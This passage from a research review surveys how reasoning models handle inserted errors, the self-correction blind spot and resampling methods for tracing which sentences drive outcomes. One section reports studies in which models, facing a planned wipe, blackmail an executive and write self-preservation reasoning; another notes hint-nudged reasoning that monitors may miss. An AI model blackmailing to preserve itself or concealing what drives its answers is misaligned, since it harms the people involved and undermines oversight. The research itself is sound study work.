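Paraphrasing preserved the meaning of the reasoning but caused the most consistent fall in accuracy. About 15% of sentences in unchanged reasoning expressed doubt about an earlier step. Paraphrasing reduced this to 7%, and the models then expressed doubt in only 8% of the sentences that followed. Several models also wrote about 60% less reasoning afterward. After the other changes, doubt rose briefly. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt helps models recover, and forcing the word "Wait" after a change raised recovery slightly in most cases. However, paraphrasing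 also changes other features of style, so it does not isolate the effect of doubt.

Recovery also lengthened the reasoning, by 9% to 32% after a wrong step in eight of the nine models and by at least 53% after the Wikipedia paragraph in all nine. This is some evidence against pure bypass, since a model that ignored the inserted text completely would not be expected to write more, but it does not show that the model identified the error.

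### A changed result

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (March 2025) tested a much smaller change. They kept the steps of a correct chain of reasoning and altered only digits in the results. They then pasted the text into the user's message and described it as the model's previous thought. Because the text was outside the model's own turn and the model could reason again from the beginning, this was not a prefill.

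In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 and changed one digit of the 15-digit product. The model worked through the multiplication again and reached a final addition that should have given the right product, but it wrote the altered number instead. This is close to rationalisation because the answer didn't follow from the steps.

Cui and colleagues measured how far the models adopted the altered digits with

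r = D / (2D − M)

where D is the number of altered digits and M is the number that the model repeats. With one altered digit, r is 1 if the model repeats it and 0.5 if it does not, so a score of 0.5 means complete resistance. On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao each averaged 1, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67 and o3-mini averaged 0.5. Telling DeepSeek-R1 that its earlier thinking was wrong lowered its score only to 0.83. Starting its reply with a statement that the earlier thinking was wrong lowered it to 0.5, so a prefill can also help a model recover. The same prefill did not help with long multiplication, where DeepSeek-R1 made further errors.

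Six problems are too few to rank the models, but the study shows that a model can accept a wrong result even when the steps are correct, especially when the wrong result is hard to tell from the right one. In the arithmetic tests, models were generally better at resisting the wrong result when the researchers altered more digits.

### Why the recovery rates differ

| Study | Inserted text | Position | Questions | Result |
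|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Unhelpful reasoning, from a short opening to a full solution | Start of the reasoning | Not limited to those the model could solve | Accuracy fell by up to 92% of its original level |
| von Recum and colleagues | Usually one changed step | 10% to 90% through the model's own reasoning | Solved by all nine models | Most models passed almost every time |
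| Jia and Mu | One changed step | 25% to 75% through the model's own reasoning | Solved by the model being tested | Gemma gave 4% to 41% wrong answers |
| Phan and colleagues | A few steps ending in a wrong sum | Start of the reasoning | Not limited to those the model could solve | DeepSeek models gave right answers after wrong reasoning on 55% to 77% of GSM8K problems |
| Cui and colleagues | Full reasoning with altered digits in the results | User's message | Solved by the model being tested | Three of five models always repeated the altered digit in word problems |

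The sharpest disagreement is between the results of Yang and colleagues and those of von Recum and colleagues. Length explains some of it, because Yang and colleagues' full texts continue to a final answer and leave a model that accepts them almost nothing to work out. But Yang and colleagues' short openings also caused large losses, even though they resemble the unrelated openings that von Recum and colleagues inserted with little effect.

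The surrounding text probably matters more in that comparison. Von Recum and colleagues always left some of the model's own reasoning about the right question before the change, so the model could return to that reasoning after an unrelated opening. Yang and colleagues put the unrelated text first, so the right question appeared only in the user's message.

Position also matters within a chain of reasoning, because an early error leaves more steps that can build on it. In Jia and Mu's study, 34% of answers were wrong when the error came a quarter of the way through, compared with 23% when it came three-quarters of the way through. The share of wrong answers was 41% when nine or more steps were left and 20% when one or two were left. A late change can still do great damage if it alters the result, as in Cui and colleagues' experiment, because the model can report that result without using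 it in another step.

The choice of questions also favors von Recum and colleagues' models. They used only problems that all nine models had solved, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that models often bypass errors in problems they find easy. Yang and colleagues used wrong solutions only for questions that a small model had failed at least once in five attempts, which excluded many of the easiest.

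The scoring rule widens the gap. If each continuation has an 80% chance of being right, at least five out of eight will be right 94% of the time, so a model can pass on most problems even though many of its continuations fail. Von Recum and colleagues found high recovery under a stricter rule that required all eight to succeed, so scoring can explain only part of the gap.

Training may matter as well. Jia and Mu tested a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which gave fewer wrong answers than Gemma or Llama (17% on BIG-Bench Hard). However, they inserted the errors into the steps the model wrote after its reasoning had ended. If the finished reasoning was still in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from there.

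Models that often recover from inserted errors may rarely recover from their own. Phan and colleagues' figures imply that, with nothing inserted, the four models gave the right final answer in only 5% to 11% of the GSM8K cases where their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. One reason is that the two kinds of error affect different problems. The largest DeepSeek model normally answers about 95% of these problems correctly, so most inserted errors occur in problems it can solve. Its own errors are concentrated in the few that are difficult for it, where solving the problem again is less likely to help.

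Natural errors may also be harder to detect because they fit the text around them. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) traced the mistakes of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics. The mistakes often appeared early, and the steps after them were consistent with them. The model could still recover from some of them when it continued again from the same point. Handwritten errors are usually off-policy and may stand out more, so experiments that use them can overestimate how well a model catches its own mistakes.

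## Whether models correct or defend mistakes in their own turn

A model that builds on an inserted error may be unable to recognize the error, or it may have that ability but fail to use it in its own turn. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's turn or in the user's message. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message evidently has the knowledge needed to correct it.

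### The same error in two places

In Tsui's simplest example, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. When Tsui inserted "The answer is 3." into the model's turn, the model ended the turn there. When the same words came from the user, it replied that the answer was 2. Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

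Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model gets the final answer right despite the error. If a model is right on 80 of 100 problems when the error is in the user's turn and on 20 when the error is in the model's own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. A weaker model that scores 40 and 10 has the same blind spot, because the measure depends only on the ratio of the two accuracies.

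The benchmark has three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 GSM8K word problems with an error that GPT-4.1 added to each solution, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models had made on their own. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, but individual models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off recovered from 0.4%.

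The two conditions differ in more than who appears to have made the error. A user's message calls for a reply, but "The answer is 3." is already a complete answer, so when it appears in the model's own turn, the model can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role label from the effect of the text's position.

The 64.5% figure also comes from inserted errors. Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. They could have caught the ones they corrected, but they may not have known enough to correct the rest. Inability may therefore explain more of a model's natural errors than the 64.5% figure suggests.

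### A forced "Wait"

If a model can correct an error but tends not to, a small intervention might be enough to make it do so. Tsui inserted a single word after the error and let the model continue. The table shows average accuracy for the 14 models.

| Condition | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Same error, then "However" | 90% | 60% | 44% |
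| Same error, then "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| Same error, then "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| Error in the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89%, to about 7%. The word gives no information about the right answer, so the models could already work it out in most of these cases. But it does keep the turn open and hint that something is wrong. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, and half of the trivial questions have only two possible answers, so a model could get that half right by reversing whatever answer came before "Wait". This would not work on the word problems, where the model has to calculate the answer.

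Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were slightly more accurate when the error was in their own turn. The Qwen3 models give the clearest comparison because the same parameters can run with or without reasoning. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B was right 12% of the time without reasoning, 84% with it, and 87% when Tsui switched reasoning off but forced "Wait". The model had the same knowledge in all three conditions, but its accuracy changed with whether it went back over the problem. Going back over the problem therefore looks more like a habit than an ability.

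### Where the habit comes from

Tsui attributes models' blind spot for their own mistakes to training data. In four common collections of training examples for chat models, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%.

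Some of that reduction in the blind spot came from lower accuracy on the user's errors. On the word problems, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own turn, but lowered it from 65% to 56% when the error came from the user.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. Eighteen of these were trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Their accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 43 percentage points, but only one began to use "wait" regularly. By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on written reasoning adopted it. The word therefore comes mostly from training text, and a model can become much better at mathematics without it.

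Kou and colleagues also inserted arithmetic errors and checked whether a word of doubt, such as "wait", followed within two sentences. In one model family, OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made these words a better indicator of errors, but also more common overall. A "wait" that a model writes on its own therefore does not necessarily mean that it has found a mistake.

Tsui also prompted correction by changing the model's activations. The difference between a model's activations for its own errors and for the user's gives a direction that tracks the conversational role. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards the user's side raised its accuracy on the word problems from 2% to 31%, while an equal shift in a random direction left it at 3%. "Wait" barely moved activations along the role direction, so it must work mostly through some other mechanism.

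### Naming an error and avoiding it

Tsui counted right answers, which a model can reach by correcting a mistake or by bypassing it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) counted only replies that explicitly identified and rejected the wrong claim. They inserted a false claim into a model's thought, kept the problems where two more turns passed without a correction, and then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory.

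Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim on 17% of 30 mathematics problems when it appeared only in the model's thought, on 43% when a user message repeated it, and on 70% when it also appeared in memory. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0%, 60% and 87%. Repeating the claim inside Qwen's thought raised the rate by only 7 points, which suggests that the attention drawn by repetition doesn't explain most of the increase.

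The effect on final answers was much smaller. Relabeling the claim changed Qwen's accuracy by at most 17 points, which was not statistically significant with 30 problems. Qwen often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can check their own claims but have not learned to treat their own reasoning as something they can reject. Their baseline also asked the model to check, while Tsui's did not, which may explain part of Tsui's larger accuracy gap.

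In another test, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B problems it had solved before. The model adopted a false claim inserted into its own thought about 83% of the time. It adopted the same claims from outside sources at most 3.3% of the time, about as often as it reached those wrong answers with nothing inserted. But when told to treat its memory as true without checking, it adopted 70% of the false claims in its memory.

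Some designers work around models' tendency to leave mistakes in their own turn uncorrected. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) has a model review its draft in a fresh session, where the draft is presented as outside material, though the paper does not measure this tendency directly. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a small model writes the first words of a reply and a larger one continues. The designers instruct the larger model to begin with a one-sentence correction if the opening is bad, rather than relying on it to recover by default.

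### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed that the blind spot depends on how disturbances in a model's activations grow as it writes. If hₜ is the model's state at step t, a small disturbance at the start changes the state T steps later by the factor

F = J₁ · J₂ · … · J_T, where Jₜ = ∂hₜ / ∂hₜ₋₁

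Each Jₜ measures how strongly one state depends on the previous one. Each state contains many numbers, so F is a matrix, and its *spectral radius* ρ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If each state were a single number, three steps that each multiply a disturbance by 1.1 would give ρ ≈ 1.33, and three that each multiply it by 0.9 would give ρ ≈ 0.73.

The first theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. An error of its own then persists and makes the wrong continuation look likely. The second states that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when

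κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where κ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the word disturbs the activations.

The theory assumes that each Jₜ has a bounded size, that F has a single largest eigenvalue, and that each state equals the previous one plus a change. The last assumption fits ordinary language models poorly, because they pass information between tokens through attention rather than through one running state. The proof also treats a model's own error as a disturbance in its activations and a user's error as text. Both are text in Tsui's benchmark, so the theory assumes the difference it is meant to explain.

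The second theorem has further problems. Its threshold is negative when ρ is above 1, so any word should trigger correction. Petrova and Vejsiu accept that the threshold is meaningless in that range, but their first theorem places the blind spot there. To account for "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below their measured κ of 0.243. But under the first theorem, there is no blind spot to remove at ρ = 0.95. Their proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it.

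In the paper's measurements, ordinary text models had ρ between 1.08 and 1.42 and blind spots of 61% to 70%, while models trained by reinforcement learning had ρ between 0.74 and 0.91 and blind spots of 8% to 14%. The two groups differ in many other ways, so ρ may not be the cause of the difference in blind spots. The results are also inconsistent, because the paper reports an average blind spot of 64.5% for its four text models before any intervention, but its separate figures for those models average about 36%.

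### Reasons for a forced verdict

A model can leave an error uncorrected without defending it. To test for rationalisation, researchers can insert a wrong conclusion and examine the reasons the model gives for it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) did this with LLaDA-8B, a *masked diffusion model*. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, so an experimenter can set the conclusion first and let the model write the justification around it.

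The task was to judge real-world claims as true or false from evidence in the prompt. Devasier forced the wrong verdict, and a second language model classified the justifications:

| Justification | Share |
|---|---|
| Contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one | 44% |
| Supported the wrong verdict through faulty logic | 37% |
| Supported it with invented facts | 13% |
| Other faults | 6% |

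One example of faulty logic involved the claim that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. The model treated evidence that the region had never been on the agenda in question as proof of removal. In another case, it rejected a true claim about the date of a judge's confirmation by inventing a different date.

LLaDA could not change the verdict, so the closest it could come to recovering was to contradict the verdict in its justification. It also gets about 14% of these claims wrong when no verdict is forced, so some of the faulty justifications may reflect its own mistakes rather than the forced verdict. The result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model writing justifications of about 48 tokens.

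The faulty justifications could mislead the model in turn. Devasier hid the verdicts, removed telltale words such as "true" and "refuted", and had LLaDA choose a verdict from each justification. It chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 97% with justifications written by people.

Left-to-right models can also distort their reasoning to reach a given answer. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models for reasoning that could lead a student to a particular wrong answer. In one case the model correctly worked out 18, then changed the calculation without justification to reach 36. Because the task required a wrong answer, this shows that a model can rationalise on request, but not that it tends to do so unprompted.

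### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Some models appear to settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations just before the reasoning began. On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the probes ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at least 98% of the time. On logic puzzles, where reasoning helped the models most, they did so 69% to 88% of the time.

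They then *steered* the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations at every token of the reply, to push them from a right answer towards the wrong one. This often changed the answer, and more often than adding random directions of equal size. A language model judged whether the resulting reasoning contained false statements and whether the conclusion followed from it. The shares below come from a random sample of 200 wrong answers.

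| Label | What the reasoning does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | States something false that supports the answer | Calls the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player, so a free throw is plausible | 24% |
| Non-entailment | States true facts, then draws a conclusion that does not follow | Says limes are the cheapest fruit, then calls that statement implausible | 20% |
| Hallucination | States something false, and the conclusion does not follow either | Misdescribes the order of three birds, then rejects a correct statement about it | 54% |

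The judge found the reasoning sound in the remaining 2%, which must be a mistake because every answer was wrong. On a second pass, it gave the same label 82% of the time. Hallucination became more common with stronger steering, so many hallucinations probably come from general damage to the model's reasoning.

Confabulation is the best evidence here that an early answer can shape the reasons a model gives for it. But the steering acted on every token, so it could have directly made false statements more likely. It also acted on the final answer, which might explain why some conclusions did not follow from the correct reasoning before them. Steering had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model tested.

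Inserted reasoning can change a model's early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, 52% to 78% of answers to the anachronism questions changed.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied an early mistake that the model made on its own. Qwen3-8B was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Driving is the only sensible answer because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Reasoning first helped only slightly. In one run, the model considered that the car might already be near the car wash, then moved on without settling the point and recommended walking.

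A model can also repeat a wrong answer after reasoning because it lacks the knowledge to correct it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used a prefill to make a model answer forecasting questions immediately. On 67% of questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model usually gave after reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually missing from the candidates the model had considered, which suggests missing knowledge more than commitment to the first answer.

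### Three kinds of doubling down

People use "doubling down" on a mistake to describe three different model behaviours. In the pencil sum, silent continuation means building on the wrong figure of 92, and invented support means justifying it with false arithmetic. Insistence would mean confirming the 92 when the user asks whether it is right. Only invented support and insistence defend the error, and a test needs a follow-up question to detect insistence.

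Most of the failures that Tsui and Chen and colleagues counted could be silent continuation, since a missing correction alone counted as a failure. Identifying invented support requires checking the model's claims against the facts. *TuringSpace* (2026), which tested models on interactive visual puzzles, recorded cases in which a model formed a wrong belief and then reported seeing something on the screen that was not there. Most often, the model looked again and repeated its first misreading. Such a report supports the mistake, but the model may have misperceived the screen again rather than argued for a conclusion it had already settled on.

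Studies of whether models stick to their answers have mostly tested the models' own answers, not inserted ones. *Certainty robustness* (2026) replied "You are wrong!" to right and wrong answers alike. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14 of its 169 right answers, GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 of 133, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of 131. Each model also corrected 11 wrong answers. Claude therefore lost far more right answers than it gained, while Gemini was usually right when it kept its answer.

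Models rarely make excuses after they are told the correct answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, and researchers then revealed the answer and asked for an explanation. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most likely to mention stereotypes in its explanations, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the texts independently.

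A model can also apologize without changing its position. In an example from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a user disputed a model's correct statement that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model agreed with the user, apologized for its supposed error, and then gave 1989 again.

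## Resampling: continuing the same reasoning from many points

Inserting a false sum or a forced verdict shows how a model handles words that someone else chose, but not which of the model's own sentences led to its decision. To find out, researchers can delete a sentence, let the model write something else in its place, and count how often the outcome changes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed this resampling method for reasoning models in *Thought Anchors*.

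### Measuring one sentence

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the chosen sentence and generate 100 continuations. In each one, the model writes a new sentence at that point and carries on to an answer.
2. Discard the continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
3. Put the original sentence back and generate another 100 continuations after it.
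4. Compare how the two groups end.

For the second step, Bogdan and colleagues used a small network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that a program can score how similar two sentences are. For the last step, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Qi and colleagues used to compare predictions of single tokens. Here it compares final outcomes:

importance = Σₐ p₋(a) · log( p₋(a) / p₊(a) )

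The sum runs over every outcome a. Here p₊(a) is the share of continuations that end in a when the sentence stays, and p₋(a) is the share that end in a when a different sentence replaces it. Bogdan and colleagues call this sum *counterfactual importance*.

Suppose a model is deciding whether to send a threatening email, and the chosen sentence proposes the threat. With that sentence in place, 50 of 100 continuations end in a threat. After the cut, the model proposes the threat again in 60 of 100 continuations, and 30 of those 60 end in a threat. The other 40 begin differently, and 8 of them, or 20%, end in a threat. Using natural logarithms, the importance is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5), or 0.19. Without the second step, we would compare 38% with 50%, and the importance would be 0.03, because most of the continuations would still contain the proposal.

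The importance score doesn't show whether a sentence made an outcome more or less likely. If 80% of the 40 different continuations had ended in a threat, the importance would again be 0.19, although the sentence would have made a threat less likely. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) raise this objection and add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. They prefer the *advantage*, which is the probability of a chosen outcome with the sentence minus its probability over all continuations from the cut. The advantage is 12 percentage points in the original example and −12 in the altered one.

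### Where the course of the reasoning changes

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one chain of reasoning that reached the right answer and one that did not.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, continuations started at each later point reached the right answer less and less often. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the success rate rose sharply. Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test would miss this turning point, because a model forced to answer right after sentence 13 has not yet done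 the conversion and gets the problem wrong.

Across the 20 chains, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. The pattern was similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two measures based on attention agreed only weakly with resampling, with rank correlations of about 0.2.

Du and colleagues' results only partly match these. In a small Qwen model with reasoning switched on, expressions of uncertainty were again among the steps that most often mattered when the answer was right, but so were calculations. The two studies used different models and measures, so the finding that calculations matter little may not generalize.

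### Self-preservation and blackmail

In October 2025, Macar and colleagues applied the method to a decision with no right answer to calculate. They adapted a scenario that Anthropic researchers had designed to test whether models would act against their users. The model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns from the messages that an executive named Kyle Johnson will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose the affair.

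The researchers collected 80 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail, 20 from each of four models (two from Qwen, one from DeepSeek and one based on Llama). They resampled every sentence and used another model to judge whether each continuation ended in blackmail. They also labeled the sentences by function, such as self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival"), identifying leverage (a remark about the affair) and plan (a proposal to threaten Kyle).

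Counterfactual importance was roughly the same for every type of sentence. One reason is that reasoning models often return to a deleted idea a few sentences later, and the second step of the procedure misses this because it checks only the replacement sentence.

A removed idea can reappear later in the reasoning, so Macar and colleagues measured its *resilience*, the number of times they had to remove it before it stayed away. They cut the reasoning at the sentence expressing the idea, let the model continue, and searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match was close enough, they cut there and repeated the process. They then recalculated the original sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

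Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Their recalculated importance was also very low, at about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail occurred in half of the continuations, these values would correspond to a difference of 2 to 4 percentage points, and two batches of 100 continuations from the same text typically differ by more than that. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also hardly changed the blackmail rate. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them had more effect.

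Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that the sentences are closer to rationalisation than to causes. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they conclude that the sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". They are more cautious in the paper's discussion, where they do not claim definitive evidence about whether self-preservation occurs in current models, because they examine only text.

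The caution is warranted because the prompt still supplies a motive after the sentences stating it are deleted. It includes the coming wipe and an instruction for Alex to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A model could act on that instruction without writing a sentence about survival. The result is good evidence that these particular sentences have little effect, but much weaker evidence about why the models blackmail. A fairer test of the motive would change the prompt, for example by removing the threat of a wipe and keeping the affair.

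### Reasoning written under a hint

Resampling can also show how much of a hidden influence passes through the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored option B. They chose 40 problems on which a wrong hint raised the share of answers matching the hint by at least 10 percentage points. For each problem, they found a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

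They then prompted the model with the question but no hint, added the first sentence of the reasoning, and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The model rarely moved away from that answer, even though the prompt no longer contained the hint.

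Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and that these biases add up. Consistent with this, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint. A monitor that searches such reasoning for one false statement may therefore find nothing.

However, the gradual rise does not isolate the hint's effect. Every transplanted chain ended in the hinted answer, and any chain tends to push a model towards the answer it ends in, whether or not a hint shaped the chain. A better comparison would use chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

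An independent follow-up, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, adds a related control after removing repeated questions from the original data. On 28 of the remaining problems, the original model gave the hinted answer 30% of the time with no reasoning supplied and 99% with the whole chain. The same chains raised the rate from 29% to 93% in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 31% to 77% in a small Qwen model. Chains that reached the right answer without a hint were about as persuasive, raising the share of right answers by 57 percentage points in the small DeepSeek model and 48 in the Qwen model. Much of the effect therefore seems to be ordinary commitment to reasoning already in the turn.

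A hint that stays in the prompt can settle the answer earlier. Du and colleagues asked a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge everyday moral conflicts. At least one step clearly changed the likely answer in 58% of responses without a hint, compared with 15% of responses with one, because the hint usually made the model likely to give the hinted answer from the start. Macar and colleagues removed the hint before continuing the reasoning, so they measured the effect of the written reasoning alone.

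### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Many of the studies of inserted errors used handwritten changes or text from another model. Macar and colleagues argue that such off-policy edits can make reasoning seem less important than it is. They tested this in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, using sentences meant to discourage the behaviour by expressing doubt, raising ethical concerns, suggesting a pause or otherwise questioning the plan.

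The researchers compared on-policy sentences with three kinds of off-policy sentences: those written by hand, those from other models, and those the same model had written in a different context. The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose positions at random instead of the most important ones.

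A judge also compared the 128 characters before the inserted sentence with the 128 after it, and recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table includes a parallel test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Ignored, blackmail | Plan changed, blackmail | Plan changed, whistleblowing | Plan changed, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
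| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Sampled at that point (on-policy) | 11.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones, but on-policy sentences changed the plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often. Most of the remaining difference came from sentences the models acknowledged without changing the plan, which made up 21% of on-policy sentences and about 10% of off-policy ones. Nearly two-thirds of the off-policy sentences changed what came next, so these figures do not support a simple account in which models disregard text they would not have written.

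The small difference in immediate effects can be compatible with the large difference in outcomes. The window after the insertion covers only about 20 words, so a model could change its plan there and change it back later. A change of plan also need not lead away from blackmail. In one published example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" moved a model from thinking about Kyle's passcode to thinking about how his affair made him vulnerable. The judge correctly counted this as a change of plan, although the change was towards blackmail.

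In slides for the 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model may treat off-policy text as irrelevant or as not its own. Comparing handwritten sentences with sampled ones does not establish this, because the sentences also differ in content. The handwritten examples are general, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a sentence sampled at that point in the reasoning can respond to the plan under discussion. In one such sentence, the model dismissed an idea about the passcode as speculative. To separate the effect of a sentence's content from the effect of its source, researchers would need handwritten sentences that were just as specific.

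In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than on-policy ones, and the models ignored them 9% of the time, compared with 32%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. If so, their criticism applies less to the inserted-error studies, most of which used mathematics, than to studies of decisions.

*Thought Editing*, a forum post from 2026, reports the opposite result for blackmail. Inserting prepared text at random points in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reduced blackmail, while on-policy resampling was ineffective. Off-policy edits are therefore not inherently weak, but the two studies used different methods. *Thought Editing* resampled passages containing words such as "leverage" only until those words disappeared, so the model could express the same plan in other words. Macar and colleagues selected replacements by their meaning.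 The prepared text was also inserted repeatedly, about once every tenth of the reasoning, whereas Macar and colleagues measured single insertions. Repetition may overcome a model's tendency to return to its earlier course.

### What resampling cannot settle

Resampling takes so much computation that it limits how widely researchers can use the method. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Resampling every sentence of one such chain 100 times takes 14,400 continuations. If each continuation is as long as the part of the chain it replaces, the total is about 30 million tokens for a single answer. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

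They also tried a design that needed less compute, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a technology job. They generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, continued each chain only once from every sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. In one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by about 6 percentage points. This design measures the average effect of a kind of sentence, but not the effect of one sentence in one chain. *Global CoT Analysis* groups the steps of about 1,000 chains written for the same prompt. Its predictions of where a new, partly finished chain would end were better than those of several simpler methods, but still imperfect.

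Resampling only the sentences that look important would also save money, but the important ones are hard to pick out by reading. Du and colleagues found that only about 2% of steps in a small Qwen model's solutions clearly changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one chain, two very similar sentences both suggested there might be a mistake, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from 52% to 94%. The best of four language models at finding the important steps scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped a good deal when the final answer was wrong but much less when it was right.

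Limits on continuation length can create false turning points. If each continuation may use only 1,000 tokens, the success rate will jump once the remaining work fits within that limit, even if no sentence contained an insight. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) compared such continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Across 89 mathematics problems and two small models, only 1 of 178 problem-model pairs passed the test for partial reasoning whose value a fresh start could not match. In the nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, continuing beat starting again, but mostly because it reached the same success rate with fewer tokens. Length limits affect claims about a whole chain of reasoning more than comparisons of one sentence with its replacement, because the two sentences leave nearly the same number of tokens for the continuation.

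Resampling is most informative when the outcome is undecided. For this reason, Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved about half the time, and Macar and colleagues chose résumés that produced mixed decisions. When a model almost always writes the same sentence at a given point, few continuations contain an alternative, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten such continuations are unreliable. A necessary step can also appear unimportant. Du and colleagues point out that if a model restores a needed calculation every time someone deletes it, the calculation's advantage is zero.

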